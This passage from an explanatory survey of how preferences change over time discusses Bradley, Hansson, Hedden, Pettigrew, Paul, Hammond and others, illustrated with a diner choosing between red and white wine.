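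Bradley supports the formula with a rough money pump. Red with meat is worth 3.6 to the diner and meat is worth 0.6, so red given meat should be worth 3. If the diner priced it at 2, a trader could sell them "red with meat" for 3.6, buy back the two parts for 0.6 and 2, and keep 1. (Bradley's text has the trades in the opposite order, which would give the diner the profit.) He admits that nobody can easily buy or sell the truth of a claim.

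Jeffrey and others instead set the desirability of X given E equal to V(X and E), which gives −4.4 for red and 1.6 for white. The diner orders white on either formula. The formulas differ on whether a fact one already takes for granted can still be good or bad news. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) answers critics of his account of conditional desire.

Jeffrey conditioning covers shifts of belief that stop short of certainty. For the diner, the new desirability of X is

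the sum over dishes of [old V(X and dish) × new P(dish given X)] − k,

where k is the sum over dishes of [old V(dish) × new P(dish)]. In the earlier example of the smell from the kitchen, the stronger smell raised the probability of fish from 0.3 to 0.6. Then k is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−1.4) = −0.6, which means that the evening looks 0.6 worse than before. Red is now worth −0.6 and white 0.6, so the diner switches to white.

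Bradley distinguishes two ways a change of belief can affect preferences. In the first, people who learn that red wine, but not white, reduces the risk of a heart attack may come to prefer red because they expect different consequences from drinking it. In the second, a hay fever sufferer who hears that the pollen count is low may come to prefer lunch outdoors, though eating outdoors has no effect on the pollen. The diner's switch is of the second kind.

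Generalized conditioning also allows the values themselves to change. The person divides the possibilities into exclusive cells and assigns each a new probability and a new desirability. The new desirability of X is then

the sum over cells of [old V(X and cell) + new V(cell) − old V(cell)] × new P(cell given X).

If beliefs stay the same, this reduces to the old desirability of X plus the sum of the changes in the cells' values, each weighted by that cell's probability given X. Suppose the cells are the four pairings of wine and dish, and the diner's liking for red with meat falls by 4 relative to the other three. Red then loses 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and falls from 1.2 to −1.6, below white's −1.2. Resetting the zero point would add the same amount to both. If a faint smell then lowers the probability of fish to 0.2, red rises to −1.2 and white falls to −1.6, so the diner prefers red again.

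The three models differ in what they hold fixed. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* sorts the possible causes of a change into information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires:

| | May change | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on a fact | Information | Prior beliefs and fundamental desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
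| Generalized conditioning | All three | None of the three |

Generalized conditioning holds fixed how the person ranks things on the supposition that a given cell is the true one. How much this rules out depends on the cells. If the diner's only cells are "meat" and "fish", fish evenings can become better or worse as a whole, but the diner's ranking of red and white wine with fish can't reverse. The taste-shift case therefore needs finer cells, with a separate one for each wine. According to a later result of Bradley's, for any coherent old and new states of mind, some division into cells will work. Generalized conditioning therefore allows any such change of taste, and spreads it consistently once the person has said where it occurred.

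Bradley acknowledges that all these rules have limits. Someone who learns about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily may change in ways that the fact learned doesn't justify, and so may someone who learns there is a snake in the house by standing on it. He regards the rules for changing beliefs more as tools for good judgment than as laws of logic.

### Changing as little as possible

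A rival approach starts from a ranking without numbers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed it in 1995, modelling it on AGM, a theory of belief revision named after its three creators' initials. In AGM, a person who accepts a new belief gives up no more of the old ones than consistency requires.

Suppose the restaurant also serves rosé, and the diner ranks red first, white second and rosé third. The diner then comes to prefer rosé to red. Adding this to the old preferences for red over white and white over rosé creates a cycle. If the diner insists on the new preference and wants a complete ranking, there are three ways out:

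| New ranking | Old preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| White, rosé, red | Red over rosé, red over white |
| Rosé, red, white | Red over rosé, white over rosé |
| Rosé, white, red | All three |

Counting reversals eliminates the last ranking but leaves a tie between the other two. In Hansson's model, a person can mark some preferences as the last to be changed. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, go further and rank the comparisons by importance. Under their procedure, a person accepts the new preference, keeps every old one that isn't part of a cycle, and restores the rest in order of importance, skipping any that would complete a cycle. If red over white matters more to the diner than white over rosé, the new ranking is rosé, red, white. If the two matter equally, the diner gives up both and keeps only rosé over red, leaving white unranked.

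Haret and Wallner prove that a short list of conditions on revising preferences characterizes this procedure. They don't address which comparisons ought to matter most.

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Working out a new set of preferences and living by it takes effort. An old preference may preserve the result of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. And people need fairly stable preferences to make long-range plans and to remain recognizably themselves. These are good reasons not to change a preference needlessly, but none of them shows that the new preference should have been accepted.

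Hansson's model also leaves out beliefs. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) adds them, and allows for options that the person had never imagined. In one of its examples, a woman who prefers fish to soup tastes a delicious soup and discovers that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. She now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. In another, a smoker gives up cigarettes so that her friends will stop nagging. At first she still craves cigarettes, but after some months she finds them repellent, without having discovered anything or changed any belief.

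### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms of Bradley

Grüne-Yanoff argues that Bradley's model is unrealistic and leaves out an important kind of preference change, in which one reversal forces others. His favourite lunch spot has 23 items on its menu. If he notices that he has changed his mind about two of them, he wants to know what this means for the other 21. But Bradley's model requires him to supply new desirabilities for all 23 items at the start, and the formula then returns the same numbers.

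This is a fair criticism of generalized conditioning. With one cell per item, he can use the formula to work out how much he now wants to eat at that restaurant, but not how to rank the items on the menu.

He also complains that the model gives ambiguous advice because it ignores which new ranking is closest to the old one. With three wines, it permits all three of the new rankings. Counting reversals narrows these to two, which tie for the fewest, but which of them is right depends on how far the value of each wine has moved, and a ranking alone doesn't show that. Suppose red was worth 10 to the diner, white 8 and rosé 5. If the diner came to prefer rosé to red because of a string of bad reds, red may have fallen to 4, and the new ranking is white, rosé, red. If the cause was a superb rosé, rosé may have risen to 11, and the new ranking is rosé, red, white. If both happened more mildly,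 rosé might now be worth 9 and red 7, which makes the ranking rosé, white, red. That reverses all three preferences, although neither wine has moved by more than 4, compared with 6 for the wine that moved in each of the other cases.

Grüne-Yanoff concedes a similar point. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants in his example both have a Pakistani chef, someone who comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan food may also have reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi food. Hansson's model can't easily represent that reason.

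Grüne-Yanoff's last criticism is that adding a measure of closeness to Bradley's model may lead to bad advice. He tries two measures. The first counts how many options get a new value, so moving the best of four wines to the bottom counts as a single change, though it reverses three preferences. The second adds up the distances that the values move, and with three wines it doesn't distinguish between the three new rankings. He prefers to count reversals because he thinks they reflect how hard it is to change one's mind. But counting reversals gives the same weight to giving up a slight preference as to giving up a strong one. His examples are good evidence against the two measures he tries, but neither measure is part of Bradley's model.

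Grüne-Yanoff has a stronger case when preferences have gaps. Suppose two diners prefer red to white and white to rosé, but only one has ever compared red with rosé. Both come to prefer rosé to white, and later white to red. The diner who never compared red with rosé can simply accept the ranking rosé, white, red. The other must give up an explicit preference, either for red over rosé or for rosé over white. Bradley's model can't represent this difference, because in it anyone who prefers red to white and white to rosé also prefers red to rosé. A Bayesian might say that the first diner should have drawn that conclusion, but people with 23 dishes to compare often won't have done so.

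### What learning a fact should leave alone

Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* combines beliefs and preferences without numbers. In the model, a person ranks complete situations by desirability and, separately, by how normal, or plausible, they are. Learning a fact changes only the ranking by normality. In the paper's example, someone who wants to eat sushi learns that the fish is old and no longer wants to. The person still ranks eating fresh sushi best and eating old sushi worst, but eating sushi would now normally mean eating old fish.

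To decide whether they prefer A to not-A, the person compares the most normal situations in which A is true with the most normal ones in which it is false. When several tie as most normal, the person can do this in three ways:

- *Strong*: every situation on one side must be better than every situation on the other.
- *Optimistic*: compare the best on each side.
- *Pessimistic*: compare the worst on each side.

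Lang and van der Torre call this way of selecting situations LTW. In Craig Boutilier's alternative, the person takes the most normal situations overall and then divides them into those with A and those without.

They then ask when a preference for A should survive learning a fact. In the table, a claim is "expected" if it holds in all the most normal situations and "unexpected" if it holds in none of them. "Order is kept" means that the situations compatible with the fact keep their order among themselves, as do the incompatible ones. "No demotion" means that no compatible situation falls below an incompatible one that it had ranked level with or above.

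| The person learns | A preference for A survives if |
|---|---|
| That A is true | Order is kept (LTW, all three ways of comparing) |
| That A is false | Order is kept (LTW, all three) |
| "A or B", where B was not unexpected without A | Order is kept, with no demotion (LTW, strong or optimistic) |
| "Not-A or B", where B was not unexpected with A | Order is kept, with no demotion (LTW, strong or pessimistic) |
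| Something expected | The whole normality ranking stays the same (LTW, all three), or the set of most normal situations does (Boutilier, all three) |
| Something expected both with A and without it | Compatible situations keep their order, with no demotion (LTW, all three), or the set of most normal situations stays the same (Boutilier, all three) |
| Something expected, where neither A nor not-A was unexpected | The set of most normal situations stays the same (LTW, all three) |
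| Something not unexpected either with A or without it | Order is kept (LTW, strong only) |

(In the row for "not-A or B", the printed condition lacks a "not" that the argument needs.)

If meat is the normal dish, the diner prefers red, by 10 to 4 on the original scale. Hearing that the dish is meat does not change this preference, as the table's rows about expected facts require. Hearing that it is fish is a surprise and reverses the preference. The guarantee in the table's last row does not cover optimists. If meat and fish are equally normal, an optimistic diner orders red, because its best outcome scores 10 and white's scores 8, but switches to white on hearing "fish", even though fish was not unexpected.

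The model loses a lot by not using numbers. Under it, the dinner guest on the bicycle would bring white wine because chicken is more likely, ignoring the chance of beef that made red the better choice.

### When the way of comparing changes

If meat and fish are equally normal, a pessimistic diner orders white wine, because its worst result is 4 and red's is 2. An optimist who became a pessimist would therefore switch from red to white without changing any belief or revaluing any pairing of wine and dish.

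Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, proves that we can't always redescribe such a switch as a change in how the person ranks situations. We could if we looked only at the choice between red and white, because an optimist who had moved white with fish to the top of the ranking would also order white. But that optimist would prefer white with fish to red with meat, while the new pessimist still prefers red with meat.

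Chang's proof generalizes this difference. Suppose that every method of extending a ranking of situations to a ranking of propositions must preserve the original ranking for propositions that each describe a single situation. A change of method then cannot affect comparisons between those propositions. If a change of ranking had the same effect as a change of method on every comparison, it could not affect them either, so the ranking could not have changed, and neither could the method.

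Chang applies this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one-third chance of saving them all. People tend to take the certain option when the choices are described in terms of survivors, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. In Chang's account, people compare worst outcomes in the first case and best outcomes in the second, while their ranking of outcomes stays the same. This is crude as psychology, because it would make a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone as attractive as a one-in-three chance, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Rules for revising a ranking of outcomes are incomplete for anyone whose way of comparing risky options can also change. Bradley's formulas don't cover such changes either, because they always take averages.

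### When different features come to matter

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, trace changes of taste to changes in which features of the options motivate a person. A businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity probably always knew that charities help people, but that fact began to motivate him only after the crash.

Their model has two main conditions. A person is indifferent between options that are alike in every feature that matters to them. And, in its simple form, the other condition is that when a new feature starts to matter, it can change the preference between two options only if they differ in that feature. Given some technical assumptions and at least three features that can each affect preferences alone, Dietrich and List prove that an official, slightly weaker version of these conditions holds exactly when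 we can represent the person's preferences by

U(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over the features j that currently matter,

where v_j(x_j) is the value of option x in respect of feature j. The values stay fixed, and only the list of features that matter can change. We can give the two wines in the taste-shift case these values:

| | Familiarity | Price | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 3 | −2 |
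| White | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When only familiarity and price matter, red is ahead 8 to 6. At the table, freshness starts to matter too, and white is ahead 8 to 6. The diner already knew that white is fresher and has learned nothing new. Features can also stop mattering, and Dietrich and List stress that this is hard to describe as learning. For example, a diner who becomes rich may stop caring about the price without forgetting it.

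Unlike generalized conditioning, this model rules out some changes of taste. When freshness matters, it shifts the comparison by 4 towards white, regardless of which other features matter. With ten features there are 1,024 possible lists of what matters, and the same ten sets of values must fit the preferences under every list.

The model is less restrictive if we can choose the features after seeing the preferences. Dietrich and List allow an interpretation on which any violation of their conditions shows only that we have divided up the features wrongly. They also allow a more demanding interpretation, on which the features must have some independent psychological reality, and only this interpretation makes the model testable.

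On either interpretation, the model doesn't determine which features ought to matter. Freshness might start to matter to the diner because of long experience with fish, or because the waiter wants to sell off a case of white wine.

### Consistent rankings and broken plans

Someone who follows Bradley's rules, the minimal-change procedure or Dietrich and List's model has a ranking without cycles after every change. The diner in the taste-shift case also has a ranking without cycles before dinner and a different one at the table, but the plan to leave the order open and then drink red still fails.

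Bradley's cells help to explain why. Dynamic consistency requires the diner to rank red and white at the table as they ranked them beforehand, supposing the meal was fish. Generalized conditioning would guarantee this if "fish" were a single cell. But because the diner's taste shifts, red with fish and white with fish must go in separate cells, and the guarantee does not cover how the two compare.

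A series of changes can satisfy the rules at every step and still lead nowhere. Suppose a diner who ranks red, white, rosé holds a voucher for a glass of red:

1. On Monday they come to prefer rosé to red, and revise their ranking to rosé, red, white.
2. On Tuesday they come to prefer white to rosé, and revise it to white, rosé, red.
3. On Wednesday they come to prefer red to white, and are back to red, white, rosé.

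Each revision reverses only two preferences, the fewest possible. If the diner pays a small fee each day to exchange the voucher for the wine they have just come to prefer, they end up with red again, having paid three fees. The same thing happened to Alex with his computers, though the diner never had cyclic preferences.

The rules also don't determine whether a person should welcome a foreseeable change of taste. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, a person is excited about a holiday and can book it now or sleep on it, with a 50% chance of deciding by morning that it isn't worth the price. In the other, a person at a market thinks that the goods are never worth the price, and can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, with a 50% chance of being talked into buying. The two decision trees have the same structure and numbers, yet it seems wise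 to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers. Cadilhac and colleagues attribute the difference to a standing preference not to be impulsive, which gives the person a reason to trust overnight doubts but not enthusiasm from a sales pitch.

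## The views that each moment is judged alone or that preferences across time are weighed together

Bradley's rules and the minimal-change procedure both require a person's new preferences to fit with their old ones. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden denies that rationality ever requires a person's preferences at different times to fit together. On his view, what the diner should do at the table depends only on the diner's state of mind at that moment. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also denies that an earlier plan has any special authority, but he thinks a person should choose by averaging what their past, present and future selves want.

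### Time-slice rationality

A time slice is a person at a single moment. MIT's *Using reason, again and again*, a profile of Hedden that followed his 2015 book *Reasons without Persons*, quotes him as saying that the time slice is "the locus of rationality". He states the view as two principles:

- *Synchronicity*: what attitudes a person ought to have at one time does not directly depend on their attitudes at other times.
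- *Impartiality*: a person's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The word "directly" allows the past to matter through memory. A diner who remembers enjoying white wine last week has evidence about white wine, just as they would if a friend had enjoyed it.

The paper is about belief. In one of its examples, a physicist called Frank adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without getting any new evidence. At a conference in Frankfurt, the physicists hold at least a dozen different views. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't, which suggests that one person's views should be consistent over time in a way that different people's views needn't be. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stayed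 the same and can't have supported all four views.

If this diagnosis of Frank is right, it doesn't apply to the diner in the taste-shift case. The diner's evidence doesn't settle which wine to like, so neither the earlier taste nor the later one is a mistake, and on this view no further rule forbids having one and then the other.

The first of Hedden's two main arguments uses puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman, but we can work out what each duplicate should believe from its evidence without settling that dispute. Conditionalization, however, requires people to start from their own earlier probabilities, so to apply it we would need to know whether the woman's probabilities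 count as the duplicate's own.

Plans raise the same puzzle. If the woman had resolved to drink red wine that evening, it would be unclear whether one duplicate, both or neither had to keep the resolution. McClennen's partnership of selves offers a partial answer, because it requires only common interests.

The second argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which is one's present state of mind. This is convincing for a diner who has forgotten the plan to order red. It is less convincing for a resolute diner who remembers the plan and still intends to follow it, because that intention is part of the diner's present state of mind.

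Hedden would replace conditionalization with a rule that a person's beliefs should fit their present total evidence. People usually keep their old evidence as they gain more, so those who follow the rule will have fairly stable beliefs anyway. A diner who hears "fish" in the learning case will switch to white wine under either rule.

### The Russian nobleman

A person who makes a sensible choice at each moment can still end up badly off. In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2015), Hedden adapts Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, and he knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he does both, the donations cancel each other out.

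| | Younger self's ranking | Older self's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the younger self gives | 1st | 4th |
| Neither gives | 2nd | 2nd |
| Both give | 3rd | 3rd |
| Only the older self gives | 4th | 1st |

Each self does better by giving, whatever the other does. So both give, though both would have preferred that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. We don't usually conclude that either suspect is irrational, or that together they make up one irrational person. Hedden treats the nobleman's two selves the same way.

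Hedden argues that a person can't choose a sequence of actions at one moment. This is his reply to the objection that the nobleman is a single person who has carried out a foolish sequence. He illustrates the point with a hiker at a flooded creek who could wade across but doubts that she can. It would be wrong to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. He concludes that an option must be something the person can do and believes to be fully under their control, and that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Only present decisions meet all these conditions. At 20, the nobleman can *decide* to give to the left and never to the right, but he can't perform the whole sequence.

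Whether he makes a mistake then depends on what he believes about his own resolve:

- If he rightly thinks that his older self will do whatever he now decides, he should decide to give to the left and never to the right. Signing the contract and leaving the rest open would be irrational.
- If he thinks this but is wrong, he may make that decision, sign, and then change his mind at 60. Both decisions were sensible, and the money was lost because of a false belief.
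- If he thinks that he can't control his older self, signing is sensible, and so is the second donation 40 years later.

Similarly, if the diner in the taste-shift case expects a resolution to hold, they should leave the order open and resolve to drink red. Otherwise, they should pay the 0.5. This is close to Rabinowicz's wise choice. But if the resolution fails, Hedden does not criticize the later self for ordering white.

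He doesn't excuse everyone who loses money by trading. Alex, who traded his computers in a circle, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. There can't be more reason to want A than B, more to want B than C, and more to want C than A, so not all of Alex's preferences can be supported by reasons. That would be a fault even if nobody offered him a trade. This argument doesn't apply to the diner with the wine voucher, whose ranking made sense each day.

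DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to reject dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality. Other philosophers think the view leaves out requirements that apply over time. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some requirements apply to mental processes, such as reasoning, which take time. Hedden replied that he could accept these requirements if they derived from more basic ones about single moments, so that a pattern of reasoning was good because it tended to produce better attitudes. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that at least one requirement over time exists, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who decides in June to eat out on their birthday but never chooses a restaurant seems to have gone wrong, even if they didn't have to choose on any particular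 day.

Hedden holds that stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful but not required by rationality. That seems acceptable for one change of taste in wine, but it is harder to accept for someone who abandons a career every week, since the worst Hedden can say of them is that they have an unfortunate condition.

### Weighing the selves together

Hedden (2017) holds that, for purposes of rational evaluation, a person's earlier and later selves are related in the same way as two different people. Pettigrew starts from a similar thought but concludes that the two selves can look for a compromise between what they want, as two people can when they have to choose together.

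In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft that became a book the following year, Pettigrew (2018) says he came to the problem after wondering for over a decade whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might change how much he valued time with friends. His answer was to treat himself as what he later called "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values.

On this account, the utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities that one's past, present and future selves give it:

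(weight of self 1 × its utility) + (weight of self 2 × its utility) + …, where the weights add up to 1.

The person then maximizes expected utility as usual. Pettigrew averages only the utilities. He uses the person's present probabilities, because these already reflect the evidence that the earlier selves had.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. The conservation job is worth 5 to her now and would still be worth 5 later. Police work is worth only 3 to her now, but it would teach her to value conformity, and her later self would value it at 10. If we ignore her past and give her present self a weight of w and her later self 1 − w, police work is worth 3w + 10(1 − w). This is more than 5 if w is less than 5/7, in which case she should join the police.

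For the taste-shift case, suppose again that both selves dislike the fee equally:

| Weights | Free red | Red with the fee | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, judged by either self | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 0.7 to oneself, judged by the earlier self | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 to oneself, judged by the later self | 6.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

With equal weights, the two wines tie at 7, so the diner has no reason to pay the fee and can choose either wine at dinner. But if each self gives itself a weight of 0.7, the earlier self still favours red and the later self white, each by 0.8. The earlier self therefore pays the fee to prevent the later choice. Concern for the later self only lowers the largest fee worth paying from 2 to 0.8.

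The conflict remains because the weight on the taste for red changes from 0.7 in the morning to 0.3 by dinner. If it stayed at 0.7, both selves would score red 7.4 and white 6.6, and the diner could leave the order open and still ask for red. If it were 0.3 throughout, both would choose white. Any fixed weights give the diner one unchanging set of utilities, so the results about dynamic consistency and free information apply again. To guarantee coherent choices, the weights must stay the same over time, though a small change may do no harm in a particular case. If the weight on the taste for red fell only from 0.9 to 0.6, the diner would still prefer red at dinner.

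The nobleman can avoid wasting the money with less agreement than this. Suppose that each of his selves gives the four results utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. If each self gives itself a weight of more than two thirds and the other self the rest, both still donate and the money is wasted. If each gives itself less than two thirds, neither donates, even though they still disagree about politics.

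### Which weights to use

Pettigrew doesn't accept that the weights should stay fixed. He thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, and he raises two objections to those. The first is that equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions. He would have to give the values of the man he will be in 50 years as much weight as his own, though he shares few memories or beliefs with that man.

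The other, which he calls the Stoic objection, is that people's values tend to adapt to their surroundings, so equal weights will often favour whichever option does most to make a person content with what they get. Suppose a hypnotist could make the diner love tap water. Water is worth 2 to the earlier self and would be worth 14 to the later one. With equal weights it scores 8 and beats both wines. If the earlier self gets a weight of 0.7, water scores only 5.6.

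A similar worry arises about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but a nudge can pass this test by changing what the person values. Pettigrew later used his account to look for a better test.

Pettigrew is sympathetic to Parfit's idea that people may reasonably care less about selves to whom they are less connected, for example by memories and beliefs. A diner who follows this idea will give most weight to the present self, which keeps changing. Pettigrew accepts that preferences will therefore switch, and he denies that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational. His theory is therefore much more useful for deciding how to consider one's other selves than for bringing those selves into agreement.

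Strohmaier and Messerli describe the philosopher Isaacs's response that there is nothing to average, because a person should maximize expected utility by their present beliefs and values, even if this frustrates a future self. They also discuss Edna Ullmann-Margalit's suggestion that people ask which preferences they would prefer to have. This may help someone who is ashamed of a craving, but preferences about preferences can change too. Strohmaier and Messerli find averaging more promising than either alternative. They worry, however, that Pettigrew relies on partly moral ideas to set the weights, such as what a person owes to a past self who made sacrifices, and it isn't obvious that someone must settle these before choosing rationally.

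### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

Averaging makes sense only if the selves' utilities are on the same scale. Doubling the later self's utilities wouldn't change its choices, but it would turn 6 and 8 into 12 and 16. With equal weights, red would then average 10 and white 11, so they would no longer tie.

Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale:

- *Imagining being each self.* The economist John Harsanyi proposed that a person can compare being one individual in one situation with being another individual in another. People may manage this for a self who differs only in taste in wine, but it is hardest for the big changes that Pettigrew cares most about.
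- *Giving every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1.* Someone who dreamed up a new and more horrible form of torture would then value lemon ice cream more, because everything else would move up the scale.
- *Finding two outcomes that both selves value equally.* Aneri may say that her liking for chocolate and vanilla ice cream hasn't changed. But a full outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and she now values every outcome with police work differently. All that has stayed the same is how much *better* chocolate makes things than vanilla.

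That last comparison fixes the size of a unit but not the zero point. A unit is enough for the diner, because the same two selves will exist whichever wine the diner orders, so adding 5 to all the later self's utilities would raise the value of both wines equally. Aneri's choice also requires a zero point. The self who loves police work will exist only if she joins the police, so adding 5 to that self's utilities would favour joining.

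Pettigrew's own answer, the *matching intervals* solution, compares how much an option's value has changed with how much two options used to differ in value. Suppose the diner can judge at the table that red has lost as much value as the earlier difference between red and white, and that white has gained the same amount. That difference was 8 − 6 = 2, so red is now worth 8 − 2 = 6 and white 6 + 2 = 8. Two such judgments fix both the unit and the zero point.

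This answer is ingenious, and people do say things like "I've gone off red about as much as I used to prefer it." But that judgment requires remembering accurately how strong an old liking was, and Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people remember such things poorly. The earlier self must also decide about the fee before the change, so it has to predict a comparison that only the later self can make from experience.

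### When a later taste can't be known in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this kind of prediction is impossible for some changes. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that both teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about most, such as having a first child or becoming a vampire.

As Strohmaier and Messerli explain the argument, people normally judge how much they would value a way of life by imagining themselves living it. Someone who has never been a parent can't accurately imagine being one, so they can't assign parenthood a utility or use decision theory to decide whether to choose it. Paul adds that statistics about other parents are too coarse to show how a particular person would find it. In her view, even accurate statistics wouldn't make the decision authentic, because the person wouldn't be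 basing it on a life they could imagine.

Pettigrew replies that a person can be uncertain about their own future utilities just as they can about anything else. Suppose 40% of relevantly similar parents value having children at 2 and 60% value it at 4. The expected value is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, and the person can use this figure without knowing what parenthood feels like. Isaacs objects that this calculation averages different people's utilities and so needs a common scale for them. Matching intervals won't easily provide one, because no parent remembers having been one of the others.

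Reuter and Messerli (2018) tried to show that the unknown value often doesn't matter. In their method, for each consideration, a person assigns a weight and divides one point between the options. For example, someone might give a weight of 0.4 to their partner's wishes, which entirely favour a child, 0.35 to money, which favours neither option, and 0.25 to what parenthood would be like, which is unknown. Having a child then scores at least 0.575 and remaining childless at most 0.425, even if parenthood would feel dreadful. In their survey, people often gave the experience itself a weight too low for its unknown value to change the result. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give the experience a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

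Mathony and Messerli compared forecasts of happiness and found that people were no more often wrong about transformative experiences than about other experiences. This counts against Paul's claim that there is a special barrier to imagining transformative experiences, though it is not very reassuring about forecasts in general.

Paul proposes choosing based on how much one wants to discover what the new life is like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a person can want this without imagining the new life at all, so the choice would not be authentic by Paul's own standard.

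Uncertainty about later tastes doesn't by itself make choices incoherent. A diner who thinks there is a 50% chance of coming to prefer white wine can plan for both possibilities, as Kreps's diner did, and follow that plan whichever taste develops. Planning is harder for someone who can't list the tastes they might acquire. They are like the diner who had never considered that the kitchen might serve only omelettes, and their plan doesn't cover what happens next.

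## Whether outcomes that can no longer happen still matter

Two restaurants both announce that they are serving fish, and at each the diner can have red wine, worth 2, or white, worth 8. If they had cooked meat instead, the first restaurant would have poured its best red and the second vinegar. Separability requires the diner to rank the available red and white the same way at both restaurants, because neither the best red nor the vinegar is still possible.

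Diners who maximize expected utility automatically ignore the part of a plan that can no longer happen, because they value the fish and meat parts separately. Someone who rejects expected utility may think that a plan's value also depends on how its parts fit together, for instance on whether safety in one part makes up for a gamble in another. They may therefore see no reason to ignore the part that didn't happen.

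Economists often call separability "consequentialism", which has little to do with the ethical theory of that name. Versions of it differ in how much of the past they exclude. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) defines it as independence from history and from eventualities that the person can no longer reach. Bastianello and colleagues use a narrower condition, under which a person who learns that an event E is true should be indifferent between two options that have the same results wherever E is true.

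This narrower condition follows from the strict form of dynamic consistency given earlier. If f and g have the same results wherever E is true, replacing g with f in those cases changes nothing, so the person must have been indifferent to the replacement beforehand. Dynamic consistency then requires them to be indifferent between f and g after learning E. Anyone who rejects separability therefore also has to weaken dynamic consistency. They can let the later ranking of f and g depend on h, what would have happened without E, and require only that the ranking match the plan that contained that h. The person still carries out their plan, but may choose differently between the same two wines at the two restaurants.

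### From separability to expected utility

Peter Hammond's theorem of 1988, in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, covers decision trees that contain choices, chance events with known probabilities, and uncertain facts whose probabilities nobody knows. It assumes the following:

- The person has some way of choosing in every finite tree that one could build from a given set of outcomes.
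- Every branch at a chance event has a probability above zero.
- The person is consistent in subtrees. On reaching a later point, they choose as they would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Only consequences matter. If two trees offer the same prospects, the person ends up with the same ones, whatever the order of choices and events.

Hammond proved that such a person's choices reveal a ranking that satisfies independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. If the choices are also continuous, the person must maximize expected utility. According to Hammond's abstract on the University of Warwick website, other familiar assumptions then yield subjective probabilities and Bayes' rule.

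A coin toss shows where independence comes from. In one tree, the person chooses before the toss between "X if heads, Z if tails" and "Y if heads, Z if tails". In the other, the coin is tossed first, then tails gives Z and heads lets the person choose between X and Y. The two trees offer the same prospects, so the person must end up with the same one in both. Consistency in subtrees means that after heads, the person chooses as if X and Y had always been the only options. Someone who picks X over Y must therefore also pick "X if heads, Z if tails" over "Y if heads, Z if tails", whatever Z is.

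Many people don't choose this way. In Maurice Allais's example, a person draws one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11. The other 89 tickets pay the same under both options. When those 89 tickets pay $1 million, many people take the safe option, which then guarantees $1 million. When the 89 tickets pay nothing, many of the same people take the gamble. Suppose they learn, before choosing, that the ticket is not one of the 89. Whatever those tickets would have paid, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Separability therefore requires the same choice in both cases, but these people's preferred plans were to take the safe option in one case and the gamble in the other.

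Etchart-Vincent restates Hammond's result using a principle called *reduction*, under which a person values a plan exactly as they would value a single choice, made at the start, with the same results. Given a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, someone who satisfies reduction and separability is dynamically consistent if and only if they satisfy independence. People with Allais's preferences violate independence, so they must give up at least one of reduction, separability and dynamic consistency.

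The theorem's assumptions already exclude changes of taste, so it is not an argument against them. The diner in the taste-shift case would pick red if choosing now and white if choosing at the table. Both decision trees offer the same two wines, so these choices violate Hammond's conditions even though no risk is involved.

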